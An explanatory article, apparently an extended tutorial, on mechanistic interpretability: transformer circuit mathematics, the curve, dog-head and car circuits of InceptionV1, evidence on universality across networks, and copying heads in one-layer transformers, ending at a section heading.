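# Circuits in Small Neural Networks and What They Show About Large Ones

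## Neural networks, circuits and the reasons for starting small

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Developers choose a training objective and a body of data, and an optimisation procedure gradually changes the weights until the network scores well on the objective. The talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* compares training with ordinary software development, where a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary file. Training produces the finished parameters without any source code. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to recover something like that missing source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the full ambition as a complete specification of a network's computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

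In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) judged that the field was still far from meeting most of its scientific and engineering aims. One approach has been to study networks small enough to inspect. In 2020 the online journal Distill began a series of short articles on InceptionV1, an image classifier with about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group of people to examine one at a time. In December 2021 researchers at the AI company Anthropic turned to the transformer, the type of network behind language models, starting with very simple versions. Whether findings from such networks carry over to large ones is a separate question, and examining it properly requires knowing how both kinds of network work.

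### Multilayer perceptrons

The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is the plainest kind of neural network. Its input is a vector, that is, a list of numbers. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. With input weights $W_I$, biases $b$ and output weights $W_O$, an MLP with a single layer of neurons computes

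$$y = W_O\,\text{ReLU}(W_I x + b).$$

Without the nonlinear function, a hundred layers would be equivalent to one, because the product of two matrices is another matrix.

A single neuron can carry out a recognisable operation. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. The sum before the ReLU is 1 if both inputs are 1, and zero or less otherwise, so the neuron computes the logical AND of its inputs.

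### Transformers

The transformers discussed here are decoder-only language models, which predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes these models in a form that is mathematically equivalent to the standard one and easier to analyse, though inefficient to run. The account below uses that form.

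Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix $W_E$ assigns each token a vector. At every position in the text, this vector is the first term of a running sum called the residual stream. Each later component takes the current sum as input and adds its output to it. Components never overwrite one another, so a later component can delete what an earlier one added only by adding its negative.

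Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, a head computes a query $W_Q x_i$ and a key $W_K x_j$, where $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The dot product of query and key is a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to 1, and a head "attends" to a token when it gives that token a large weight. The head then adds to the residual stream at position $i$ the vector

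$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j .$$

Two separate products of weights determine what an attention head does. The QK circuit, built on $W_Q^T W_K$, determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV circuit, built on $W_O W_V$, determines how an attended token affects the output. This separation lets an analyst study where a head gets its information without knowing what the head does with it.

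In each layer, an MLP follows the attention heads. It acts on each position separately and also adds its result to the residual stream. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and MLPs account for about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Training aims to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

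The table gives the sizes of these matrices in the typical model that Elhage and colleagues studied. That model has 12 heads of 64 dimensions each, so its residual stream has 768 dimensions.

| Symbol | Role | Size (rows × columns) |
|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ | turns tokens into vectors | 768 × about 50,000 |
| $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | compute a head's queries, keys and values | 64 × 768 each |
| $A$ | holds a head's attention weights for one text | up to 2,048 × 2,048 |
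| $W_O$ | maps a head's result back to the residual stream | 768 × 64 |
| $W_U$ | turns the residual stream into logits | about 50,000 × 768 |

This description leaves out the encoding of token order, biases, and layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. Elhage and colleagues treat biases and layer normalisation as complications that an analyst can largely fold into the neighbouring weights.

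### Features, circuits and universality

Most of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the Distill series. It makes three claims, which it labels speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as the activation of one neuron or as a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of neurons. The curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curved edges at a particular angle, are an early example. This definition leaves open which properties count. Olah pointed out in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) that counting only properties people can put into words rules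 out features they do not understand, while counting every function of the input would admit "car or cat" as readily as "car". He preferred to think of features as the independent units into which a network's activations decompose, and conceded that this was fuzzy. The question matters in practice because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

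A circuit is a set of features or components, together with the weights between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. In the image model InceptionV1, for example, a neuron in a middle layer detects cars by combining earlier features that detect wheels and windows. It responds to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and to wheels at the bottom. Anyone who knows what the earlier features detect can read this rough rule from the weights. In a transformer, the parts of a circuit are often attention heads.

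Universality is the claim that similar features and circuits form in separately trained networks. Olah and colleagues thought it was probably true, but called their own evidence for it "anecdotal". They said that better evidence would require researchers to characterise several features, show that those same features (not just correlated ones) form in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them each time.

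### Reading an algorithm from weights

The AND neuron shows the difference between describing what a network does and finding out how it does it. An investigator who could not see inside the neuron might try all four combinations of 0 and 1 and conclude that it checks whether both inputs are present. That conclusion fits the four cases tested but fails for some other inputs. Examining the weights and threshold would show that the neuron adds its inputs and subtracts a threshold, so inputs of 3 and 0 produce an activation of 2 even though one input is absent.

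Nobody can fill in the table for a realistic network. Olah argued that the space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, while the parameters are a finite description of the network, even if there are hundreds of billions of them. Programmers who reverse engineer compiled software also rely on the program being finite. In his analogy, the parameters correspond to the compiled program, the activations to the computer's memory, and neurons or feature directions to variables. A weight is meaningless until one knows which features it connects, just as an instruction such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until one knows what x and y stand for.

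Much other interpretability research explains single decisions, for instance by marking the parts of a photograph that most influenced its label. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish this from mechanistic work, which studies how a network solves a general class of problems. They divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing the hypothesis.

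Testing matters because it is easy to invent a plausible story about a circuit. Olah and colleagues proposed that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of changing its weights. A more common test is ablation, in which researchers remove or replace a component's output, most simply by multiplying it by zero, and measure how the network's performance changes. A component is necessary if performance collapses without it, and sufficient if it can sustain performance after researchers remove everything around it. Little or no drop in performance is harder to interpret, because Elhage and colleagues note that two attention heads can be interchangeable, so removing either one may do little damage even though the job they share is important.

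### Why start with small models

The case for small models rests on three premises. Two are about convenience and are fairly safe.

One reason to start with small networks is that people can multiply out their weights and inspect the result. In a transformer with attention heads but no MLPs, and setting layer normalisation aside, the only nonlinear step is the softmax that produces the attention weights. If an analyst records those weights and holds them fixed, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens. The matrices along any path through the model then multiply into a single table whose rows and columns are both tokens, and each entry gives the effect of one token on the score of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the table for one head's OV circuit has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare understanding such a model to understanding a large database,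 which holds no mystery about how it works but contains far too much for anyone to keep in mind. The technique also stops working at the first MLP, because the nonlinear function inside each neuron prevents the matrices from multiplying through.

Small models are also cheap to retrain with one thing changed. Elhage and colleagues compared models with zero, one and two attention layers and found that induction heads, which continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text, develop only in models with at least two. Researchers can also train the same model several times from different random starting weights to see what stays constant. Large language models cost too much to train for this kind of experiment to be practical.

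The remaining premise, universality, still needs evidence. Without it, even a perfect understanding of a small model would not carry over to large ones. There is good reason to doubt it, because training rewards a network for its outputs, and many different settings of the weights can produce the same outputs. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) demonstrates this with three one-layer transformers, identical except for their random starting weights, trained to predict a sequence that moves among four states with fixed probabilities. All three came close to the best possible accuracy, yet their weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity (a measure of whether two vectors point the same way) near zero.

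Schiffman then looked for what the models had in common. He isolated a three-dimensional subspace in each model's 64-dimensional activations. Removing this subspace reduced accuracy to chance, and keeping only this subspace preserved accuracy. The three models' subspaces lay at nearly right angles to one another, but they held almost the same information, with correlations of about 0.99 after a suitable change of coordinates. He also fitted a linear map to the activity in each subspace, and it closely reproduced the dynamics of the original sequence.

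The three models had different weights but, by this measure, performed the same computation. Elhage and colleagues had pointed out that one can rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The difference in weights is therefore less surprising than it sounds, and a direct comparison of weights will miss real similarities. The shared computation is weak evidence about tasks that allow many good solutions, because a four-state sequence leaves little room for more than one.

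Evidence from pretrained language models is mixed. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) reports partial success in predicting a larger model's circuits from those of a smaller one, across two model families and six tasks. The predictions were best between neighbouring sizes of the same family, especially from the 1-billion to the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, and got worse as the gap in size grew.

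### What might transfer

Toy transformers are much smaller and simpler than the models people use. Elhage and colleagues hoped to find "simple algorithmic patterns, motifs, or frameworks that can subsequently be applied" to larger models, but the models they studied had at most two attention layers and no MLPs. GPT-3, their example of a large transformer, has 96 layers and alternates attention with MLPs. They wrote that their approach could probably explain less than a third of a large model, because most of a standard transformer's parameters lie in MLPs and many attention heads interact with those MLPs.

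Their stated hope has several parts that can succeed or fail separately. A circuit transfers if the same computation, built from corresponding parts connected in the same way, appears in a larger model. This is universality in the strict sense, and researchers have to check it for each circuit. Similar behaviour is not enough, since a large model might continue a repeated sequence through a different computation.

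Concepts from small models can apply to larger ones even when the specific circuits do not. The residual stream and the split between QK and OV circuits come from the architecture, so they apply to any transformer with this design, whatever it has learned. It is still unclear how much these concepts explain in a model where MLPs do a large part of the computation. Other concepts, such as the feature, are hypotheses about what training produces, and findings from a larger model could prove them wrong.

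A technique developed on a toy model may work on a large model that contains none of the toy model's circuits. Ablation only requires running a model and altering its activations, so it can be used on a model of any size, although larger models have more components to test. In a standard transformer, however, multiplying out the weights from input to output can describe only the paths that bypass the MLPs.

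## Circuits in an image classifier

InceptionV1, a working image classifier from 2014, assigns each photograph to one of the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes about a hundred breeds of dog. In 2020 and 2021 a group of researchers, most of them at OpenAI, published their findings about the model in the Distill Circuits thread. Most articles in the thread dealt with one family of neurons or one recurring pattern.

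The network is convolutional, which means that each neuron has a copy at every position in the image and that all the copies share the same weights. A copy receives input only from a small patch of the layer before it, for example five positions across and five down. The connection from one neuron to another is then a grid of 25 numbers. If $a_j(p)$ is the activation of neuron $j$ at position $p$, a neuron $k$ in the next layer computes

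$$a_k(p)=\text{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_j\sum_{d} W_{j\to k}(d)\,a_j(p+d)\Big),$$

where $d$ runs over the places in the patch. A positive weight means that activity of neuron $j$ at that place raises the activation of neuron $k$, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. Since the grid has the same layout as the patch of image, researchers can look at it as a small picture.

### The evidence for the three claims

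Olah and colleagues compared their claims about features, circuits and universality to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues accepted that one of their own claims might also be wrong.

The claim about features was the most disputed. Most researchers accepted that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubted that single neurons represent ears or cars, and some studies suggested that image classifiers rely mainly on texture. Curve detectors were a useful test case because curves fall between edges and objects in complexity. Olah and colleagues supported the claim about circuits with three worked examples: curves, dog heads and cars. They had expected messy connections but found orderly ones, often with symmetries. The evidence for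 universality was much weaker and consisted mainly of pictures of similar neurons from a few networks.

### What curve detectors respond to

The curve detectors are ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries that have a radius of around 60 pixels and face a particular direction, and the ten together cover roughly the full circle of orientations. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves, four about their behaviour and three about their weights.

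One behavioural method is feature visualisation. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to maximise a neuron's activation. For these neurons, the result is always a picture of curves. This is causal evidence, because the program made every change to increase the activation, but it covers only the most extreme responses.

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 image crops by hand without seeing how strongly one of the ten neurons had responded to them. He used four groups: curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. But the neuron was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses came from images he had not labelled as curves. When the researchers weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted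 for 55% of the neuron's total activity. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. This explanation was partly supported when they traced which parts of the images had activated the neuron and found faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

In one of the two remaining behavioural tests, the researchers gradually rotated an image that activated one curve detector. That detector's response faded, and the detector for the next orientation became active instead. In the other test, they drew artificial curves whose radius and angle they could control exactly. Some of these simple drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the average for natural images, while straight lines and sharp corners produced much weaker ones. One weakness was that changes a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations.

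These tests are strong evidence that curves are the main cause of the neurons' activity. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out a second, rare stimulus that also activates the neurons.

### How the weights compute a curve

The remaining arguments depend on the circuit itself. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who summarised the thread in his Alignment Newsletter, a weekly publication on AI safety research, gave the sequence as edge filters, then rudimentary lines, then lines and early curves, and finally curves. Layer by layer, it works as follows:

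1. Neurons in the first layer include Gabor filters, which respond to an edge at a particular angle and place.
2. The second layer combines filters of similar angle, including pairs that are negatives of each other. The resulting neurons respond to an edge whichever side is darker, and its exact position matters less.
3. The third layer joins these edges across neighbouring positions to detect lines and very small curves.
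4. The fourth layer contains early curve detectors, which also respond slightly to curves facing the opposite way.
5. The fifth layer combines lines and early curves into the ten curve detectors, which no longer respond to curves facing the opposite way.

The last step is the easiest to interpret. When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the 5 × 5 grid of weights between them has large positive values along an arc and small negative values or zeros around it. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as a check for a smaller curve running in the same direction at each point along the arc. When the early detector faces the opposite way, the weights along the arc are negative. These inhibitory weights would explain why the weak response to opposite curves disappears in the fifth layer.

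This reading is somewhat simplified. InceptionV1 connects the two layers through an intermediate step with its own ReLU, but the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together as though that ReLU were absent. They also could not explain the role of many smaller weights.

The same pattern recurs for each orientation. For a curve detector turned by 90 degrees, the arc of positive weights turns by 90 degrees as well, and its input comes from the early detector that is itself turned by 90 degrees. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, expressed this as

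$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)},$$

where $T$ stands for a transformation such as a rotation, and $T(a)$ is the transformed copy of neuron $a$. In words, the weights depend only on how the two neurons are oriented relative to each other. The general name for this property is equivariance: rotating the image has the same effect as exchanging each neuron for its rotated counterpart. A convolutional network has this property for shifts in position because its designers built it in. Nobody built in rotation, so training must have produced it, and the match is only approximate. The illustration in the article uses four detectors at right angles to one another, which the researchers chose for their clean weights.

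Equivariance makes the circuit much easier to understand, because someone who understands one orientation also understands the others. Shah estimated that this reduces the effort by a factor of about 50.

### Building curve detectors by hand

Someone who understands an algorithm should be able to write it again, and Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their own account this way in *Curve Circuits*. Chris Olah wrote a small program that filled in the weights of an artificial network according to the rules above, from edge filters up to curves, and Cammarata extended the program. According to Shah, the network has around 50,000 parameters, which its author set without looking at the original network's weights.

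The researchers then showed both sets of neurons drawn curves of many radii and orientations. The artificial curve detectors responded much as the learned ones did. This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a wrong or missing rule could have made the artificial neurons fail. It shows that the rules are sufficient to detect curves. But Shah noted that the artificial version did not handle variations in colour and texture, although the learned neurons do. The reconstruction therefore left out some of what InceptionV1 computes to detect curves, and a comparison on drawn curves was unlikely to reveal the omission.

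The team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months on it, and the family contains only ten of the network's about 10,000 neurons. Shah called the reconstruction a good validation of the method, but pointed out that large language models have billions of parameters.

### Dog heads and cars

Two circuits from later layers involve objects instead of simple shapes. One recognises a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 does this with two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, rather than by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The pathways run side by side over three layers, and at each stage the neurons for left-facing heads and those for right-facing heads inhibit each other. Neurons in a further layer then take positive input from both pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

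The grids of weights fit this interpretation in detail. Neurons for a head with a neck receive positive input from head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the areas of positive weight extend from the centre in different directions for the two orientations, so the snout ends up at the same point in both cases. This account leaves out some more direct routes from parts of the head to the later detectors.

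The car circuit begins with the neuron that combines windows and wheels, which responds to cars and apparently to little else. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron as one would expect. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

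This circuit supports the claim about circuits but complicates the claim about features. It shows that a polysemantic neuron can arise even where the network already had a clean detector for one of its meanings, so the mixing is not just a failure to separate cars from dogs. Polysemantic neurons also make weights very hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, which an analyst cannot examine individually. Olah and colleagues called such neurons a major challenge for their programme.

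### Recurring patterns

The dog-head circuit is an example of what Olah and colleagues called "unioning over cases", in which the network separately detects several versions of something and then combines them. The same pattern occurs much earlier, in the second layer, which combines detectors for edges that are dark on the left with detectors for edges that are dark on the right. Equivariance is even more common. In the early layers, many features come in families of rotated copies, and colour detectors come in families for different hues. Circle detectors appear at many scales, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. In the middle layers, rotated families become rarer and mirrored pairs replace them.

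Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "circuit motif" from systems biology, where it means a pattern of connections that recurs in many networks of genes or nerve cells. They thought motifs might matter more in the long run than individual circuits, because understanding a motif makes it easier to understand the circuits that contain it. If universality held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" that applied across models. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to study each important model separately.

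In a small experiment in their work on equivariance, Olah and colleagues trained another network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, whose design forced half of the neurons to exist in 16 rotated copies. Its accuracy was very poor because they had made no effort to tune it, but it still learned counterparts of several families that form naturally in InceptionV1, including curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur. This match is the relevant evidence, because the design guaranteed the rotated copies but did not determine which features they would contain.

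### The same features in other networks

Olah and colleagues reported seeing curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They showed examples from four networks with different designs, mostly as side-by-side feature visualisations, so the comparison was visual. They avoided relying on correlation between neurons, which earlier researchers had used, because neurons that detect different things can correlate. For example, a neuron for fur texture and a neuron for dogs' bodies would be active on many of the same photographs.

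A less obvious feature provided a better test. *Zoom In* described neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or blurred texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) identifies 15 of them in the fourth layer of InceptionV1. They help detect object boundaries, such as where a sharp object meets an out-of-focus background. Eight of the 20 neurons most strongly connected to them in the next layer help detect boundaries.

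To study how the network builds these detectors, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of weights as a combination of a few simpler components. They set the number of components to two. One is a group of earlier neurons that respond to high-frequency texture, and the other is a group that respond to low-frequency texture. Each detector's weights place the first group on one side and the second on the other, and this arrangement rotates from one detector to the next.

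They then repeated the analysis on other networks. The table combines these results with the examples in *Zoom In*. A dash means neither article gives the result.

| Network | Curve detectors | High-low frequency detectors | Depth of the high-low detectors in the network | High and low components in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | yes | yes | 33% | yes |
| AlexNet | yes | yes | 29% | yes |
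| ResNetV2-50 | yes | yes | 29% | yes |
| VGG19 | yes | yes | – | – |
| InceptionV4 | – | yes | 33% | – |
| InceptionV3 | – | yes | – | yes |

The last column is the most important because it covers the circuit as well as the feature. InceptionV1 has a narrow intermediate step that might have made the two components look artificially clean, but *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports similar components in networks without that step. This evidence comes close to the standard Olah and colleagues set for universality, but it covers only one connection between layers and one family of simple features. All the networks in the table were convolutional classifiers of photographs. The researchers also found some candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places.

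There was no comparable test for the dog-head or car circuits. Olah and colleagues left open whether the agreement on low-level features was "the exception or the rule". Edge and curve detectors seem more likely to be universal than a particular way of storing cars among dog neurons.

### The missing curve detectors

The ten curve detectors do not cover all orientations equally well. There are visible gaps, and the Distill researchers noticed that these were partly filled by neurons that respond to curves in two very different orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the network with sparse autoencoders, which other researchers had meanwhile used to extract interpretable features from language models. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary:

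$$x \approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i .$$

Here $x$ is the vector of activations at one position in the image, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of that feature, which is usually zero. The dictionary for the curve layer was eight times as large as the set of neurons it described, so it could include features that have no neuron of their own.

Gorton tested the resulting features with the same kind of drawn curves as the Distill team. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in the gaps, where no single neuron did. One of the double-curve neurons separated mainly into a detector for each of the two curves and a third feature that still detected double curves. Gorton suspected that the third feature was an error of the method and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty on active features. The double-curve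 feature weakened and the two single-curve features strengthened, as expected if the third feature was an error.

The method also helped with neurons that the original project had failed to classify. It separated one second-layer neuron into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edges. Gorton described the work as a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic survey. The work covers only InceptionV1, so it adds nothing to the case for universality. Its support for the claim about features is mixed, because curve detection looks more regular than before, but examining one neuron at a time could not reveal some of the curve features. Olah and colleagues had allowed for this by defining features as directions, though they mostly studied single neurons.

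### From images to language

By the end of 2021, Olah and others had turned to transformers. Elhage and colleagues presented their work as an attempt to do for language models what the Distill thread had done for InceptionV1. They still aimed to read algorithms from weights and look for recurring patterns, but they wrote that almost everything else had to be "significantly rethought".

Attention heads were the most obvious difference between transformers and convolutional networks. In a convolutional network, the weight between two positions is fixed once training ends, so a wheel at the bottom of the patch always contributes the same amount to the car neuron. An attention head computes the strength of the connection between two positions separately for each text. An analyst therefore has to examine the head's QK circuit as well as its OV circuit.

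The QK circuit has an unfamiliar form. A weight in InceptionV1 connects one earlier feature to one later feature. The attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$x_i^T\,W_Q^T W_K\,x_j ,$$

which is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of two inputs separately. An entry in the matrix $W_Q^T W_K$ describes a pair of features, one at the current token and one at an earlier token, and it affects the score only when both are present.

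Another problem was that the residual stream has no natural list of units to visualise. In InceptionV1, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which gives researchers a reason to expect individual neurons to mean something. Nothing comparable distinguishes the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by using their token-to-token tables, since the meaning of a token is known.

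MLP neurons should have been the most familiar part of a language model because, as in InceptionV1, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron. Yet Elhage and colleagues had little success finding ones they could interpret. In a February 2023 update, Olah cited later evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. InceptionV1 also had polysemantic neurons, but the researchers who studied it had judged its typical neuron to be understandable. Their method of naming neurons and then reading the weights between them depended on that.

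It was also unclear whether the motifs would carry over to language. Shah wondered what equivariance would look like in natural language, or whether it was specific to vision. Rotational symmetry had made the curve circuit much easier to analyze, and text has no obvious equivalent of rotating an image. Elhage and colleagues responded to these difficulties by removing the MLPs and starting with transformers made only of attention heads.

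## One attention layer: word pairs, skip-trigrams and copying

The smallest possible transformer has no attention heads and no MLPs. It turns the current token into a vector and the vector into logits:

$$T = W_U W_E .$$

No information moves between positions, so the prediction after "Barack" is the same whatever came before it. Elhage and colleagues point out that such a model can at best learn bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows any given token. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these frequencies. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, each entry of $W_U W_E$ would ideally be the logarithm of the corresponding frequency, plus a constant that depends only on the current token. The model can only approximate this, because the table's roughly 2.5 billion entries come from multiplying two matrices with a shared dimension of 768 and so cannot vary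 independently.

The name "unembedding" is slightly misleading here. If $W_U$ simply undid the work of $W_E$, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

The same product appears in every larger transformer, because the residual stream carries the embedding to the output. Elhage and colleagues call this route the direct path. In larger models, other components predict many common word pairs, and the direct path often predicts those that general grammar rules don't explain, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

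### Expanding the model into paths

Adding one layer of attention heads lets earlier tokens affect the prediction. Let $t_i$ be the token at position $i$, written as a list of about 50,000 numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Its embedding is $x_i = W_E t_i$. If $W_{OV}^h$ stands for the product $W_O W_V$ of head $h$, the residual stream after the attention layer is

$$x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_j .$$

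The unembedding then multiplies this whole sum by $W_U$. Multiplying out gives

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big)\, t_j .$$

This step is the path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term per route from input to output. Elhage and colleagues write the result for a whole text as

$$T = \text{Id} \otimes W_U W_E + \sum_h A^h \otimes \big(W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\big).$$

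The matrix to the left of each ⊗ mixes information across positions, and the matrix to the right acts on the vector at each position separately. The direct path has the identity matrix Id on the left, which mixes nothing, so it can contribute only word-pair statistics. A model with 12 heads is a sum of 13 terms, one for each head and one for the direct path. No head receives another head's output, because that requires a second layer.

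### Two tables for each head

The attention weights $A^h$ also come from the tokens. With $W_{QK}^h$ for the product $W_Q^T W_K$,

$$A^h = \text{softmax}\big(t^T\, W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E\; t\big).$$

Each head therefore has two tables with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The QK table, $W_E^T W_{QK}^h W_E$, gives the attention score between a current (destination) token and an earlier (source) token. The OV table, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, gives the effect of attending to a source token on the logit of each next token.

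With the attention weights for a text held fixed, the logits are the direct path's contribution plus a sum of OV table entries weighted by attention. A source token that receives half of a head's attention contributes half of its OV entries. The current token affects this contribution only through how much attention the source token receives.

The tutorial *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* shows how the two tables work together in a transformer with one layer and one head, trained to output the largest number in a list of two to six numbers between 0 and 63. In the QK table, larger numbers get higher scores. In the OV table, the largest entries lie on the diagonal, so every number mostly raises its own logit. Together, these let the head find the largest number and copy it. The QK table looked meaningless at first because it contained no information about position.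 The pattern appeared only after the model's position vectors were added to the token embeddings.

QK scores for different current tokens are also not comparable. Adding the same amount to all the scores for one current token leaves its attention weights unchanged, so a score of 5 for one token may produce less attention than a score of 2 for another. Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

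### What the tables contained

Together, one entry from each table involves three tokens: the source, the current token and the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this a skip-trigram and write it as "A … B C". If A appeared earlier and B is the current token, the head changes the model's predicted probability that C comes next. The researchers looked for the largest entries in the tables of their one-layer language models. They chose the source tokens in their published examples because they found them interesting, but they also published unselected lists of the largest entries.

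Most heads devoted a large part of their capacity to copying. A token that such a head attends to raises its own probability and, to a lesser extent, that of similar tokens. The QK table restricts where this happens, because the head attends mainly to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next. Some of the skip-trigrams depend on how the software splits text into tokens:

| Earlier token | Current token | Next token made more likely | Explanation |
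|---|---|---|---|
| "lambda" | a dollar sign and backslash | "lambda" | the code for a Greek letter in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| "nbsp" | ">&" | "nbsp" | the code for a non-breaking space in HTML |
| " Ralph" | "R" | "alph" | a name that is one token after a space but two tokens without one |
| "Israel" | "K" | "nes" | the start of "Knesset", Israel's parliament |

The "Ralph" case is common enough that some heads partly specialised in it. Tokenisers usually attach a space to the start of a word, so a rarer name is often a single token when it follows a space but splits in two after an opening quotation mark. When the current token is the fragment "R", the head attends to earlier whole words that might match and predicts the rest.

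This copying is a primitive form of in-context learning, since it uses earlier text to improve predictions. But an attention head in a one-layer model cannot identify what came after an earlier appearance of the current token. It relies on a general estimate, learned in training, of which tokens can follow which.

A few heads attended mainly based on position. One attended to either the current token or the one before it. A head can do this because the models give each position a vector that varies like a set of sine waves. Moving one position along the text rotates this vector, and $W_{QK}$ can apply the rotation that makes a query match the key one position back.

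### The eigenvalue test for copying

Nobody can check 2.5 billion entries by hand, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether a head copies. An eigenvector of a matrix $M$ is a nonzero vector $v$ that $M$ simply multiplies by a number $\lambda$, called its eigenvalue, so that $Mv = \lambda v$. If $M$ is an OV table and $\lambda$ is positive, $v$ is a combination of tokens that raises the logits of the same combination. Usually $v$ has both positive and negative entries and represents two opposed groups, such as singular and plural words. Each group raises the logits of its own members and lowers those of the other group.

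The tutorial gives the score as

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|},$$

which is 1 if all the nonzero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. A random matrix should have a score near 0, because it is expected to have as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. The calculation is also cheap. The eigenvalues of a product stay the same, apart from zeros, when its factors swap places, so a computer can work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of the full table.

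By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in one of the models were mainly copying, and Elhage and colleagues reached the same view by reading the tables. This is good evidence, since so many positive eigenvalues would be unlikely by chance. It is not proof. Take an imaginary vocabulary of two tokens with the OV table

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

in which each column holds the effects of one source token. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Yet the first token lowers its own logit by 1 and raises the other token's logit by 3. Elhage and colleagues warned of such cases, which can arise because the eigenvectors need not be at right angles to one another.

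They also considered looking directly at the table's diagonal, or counting how often a token raises its own score more than any other token's. These measures broadly agreed with the eigenvalues, partly because a matrix's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal. It was also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, some heads copied a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words rather than any particular token, which helped the model choose pronouns and verb forms.

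### Why "keep … in mind" also produces "keep … in bay"

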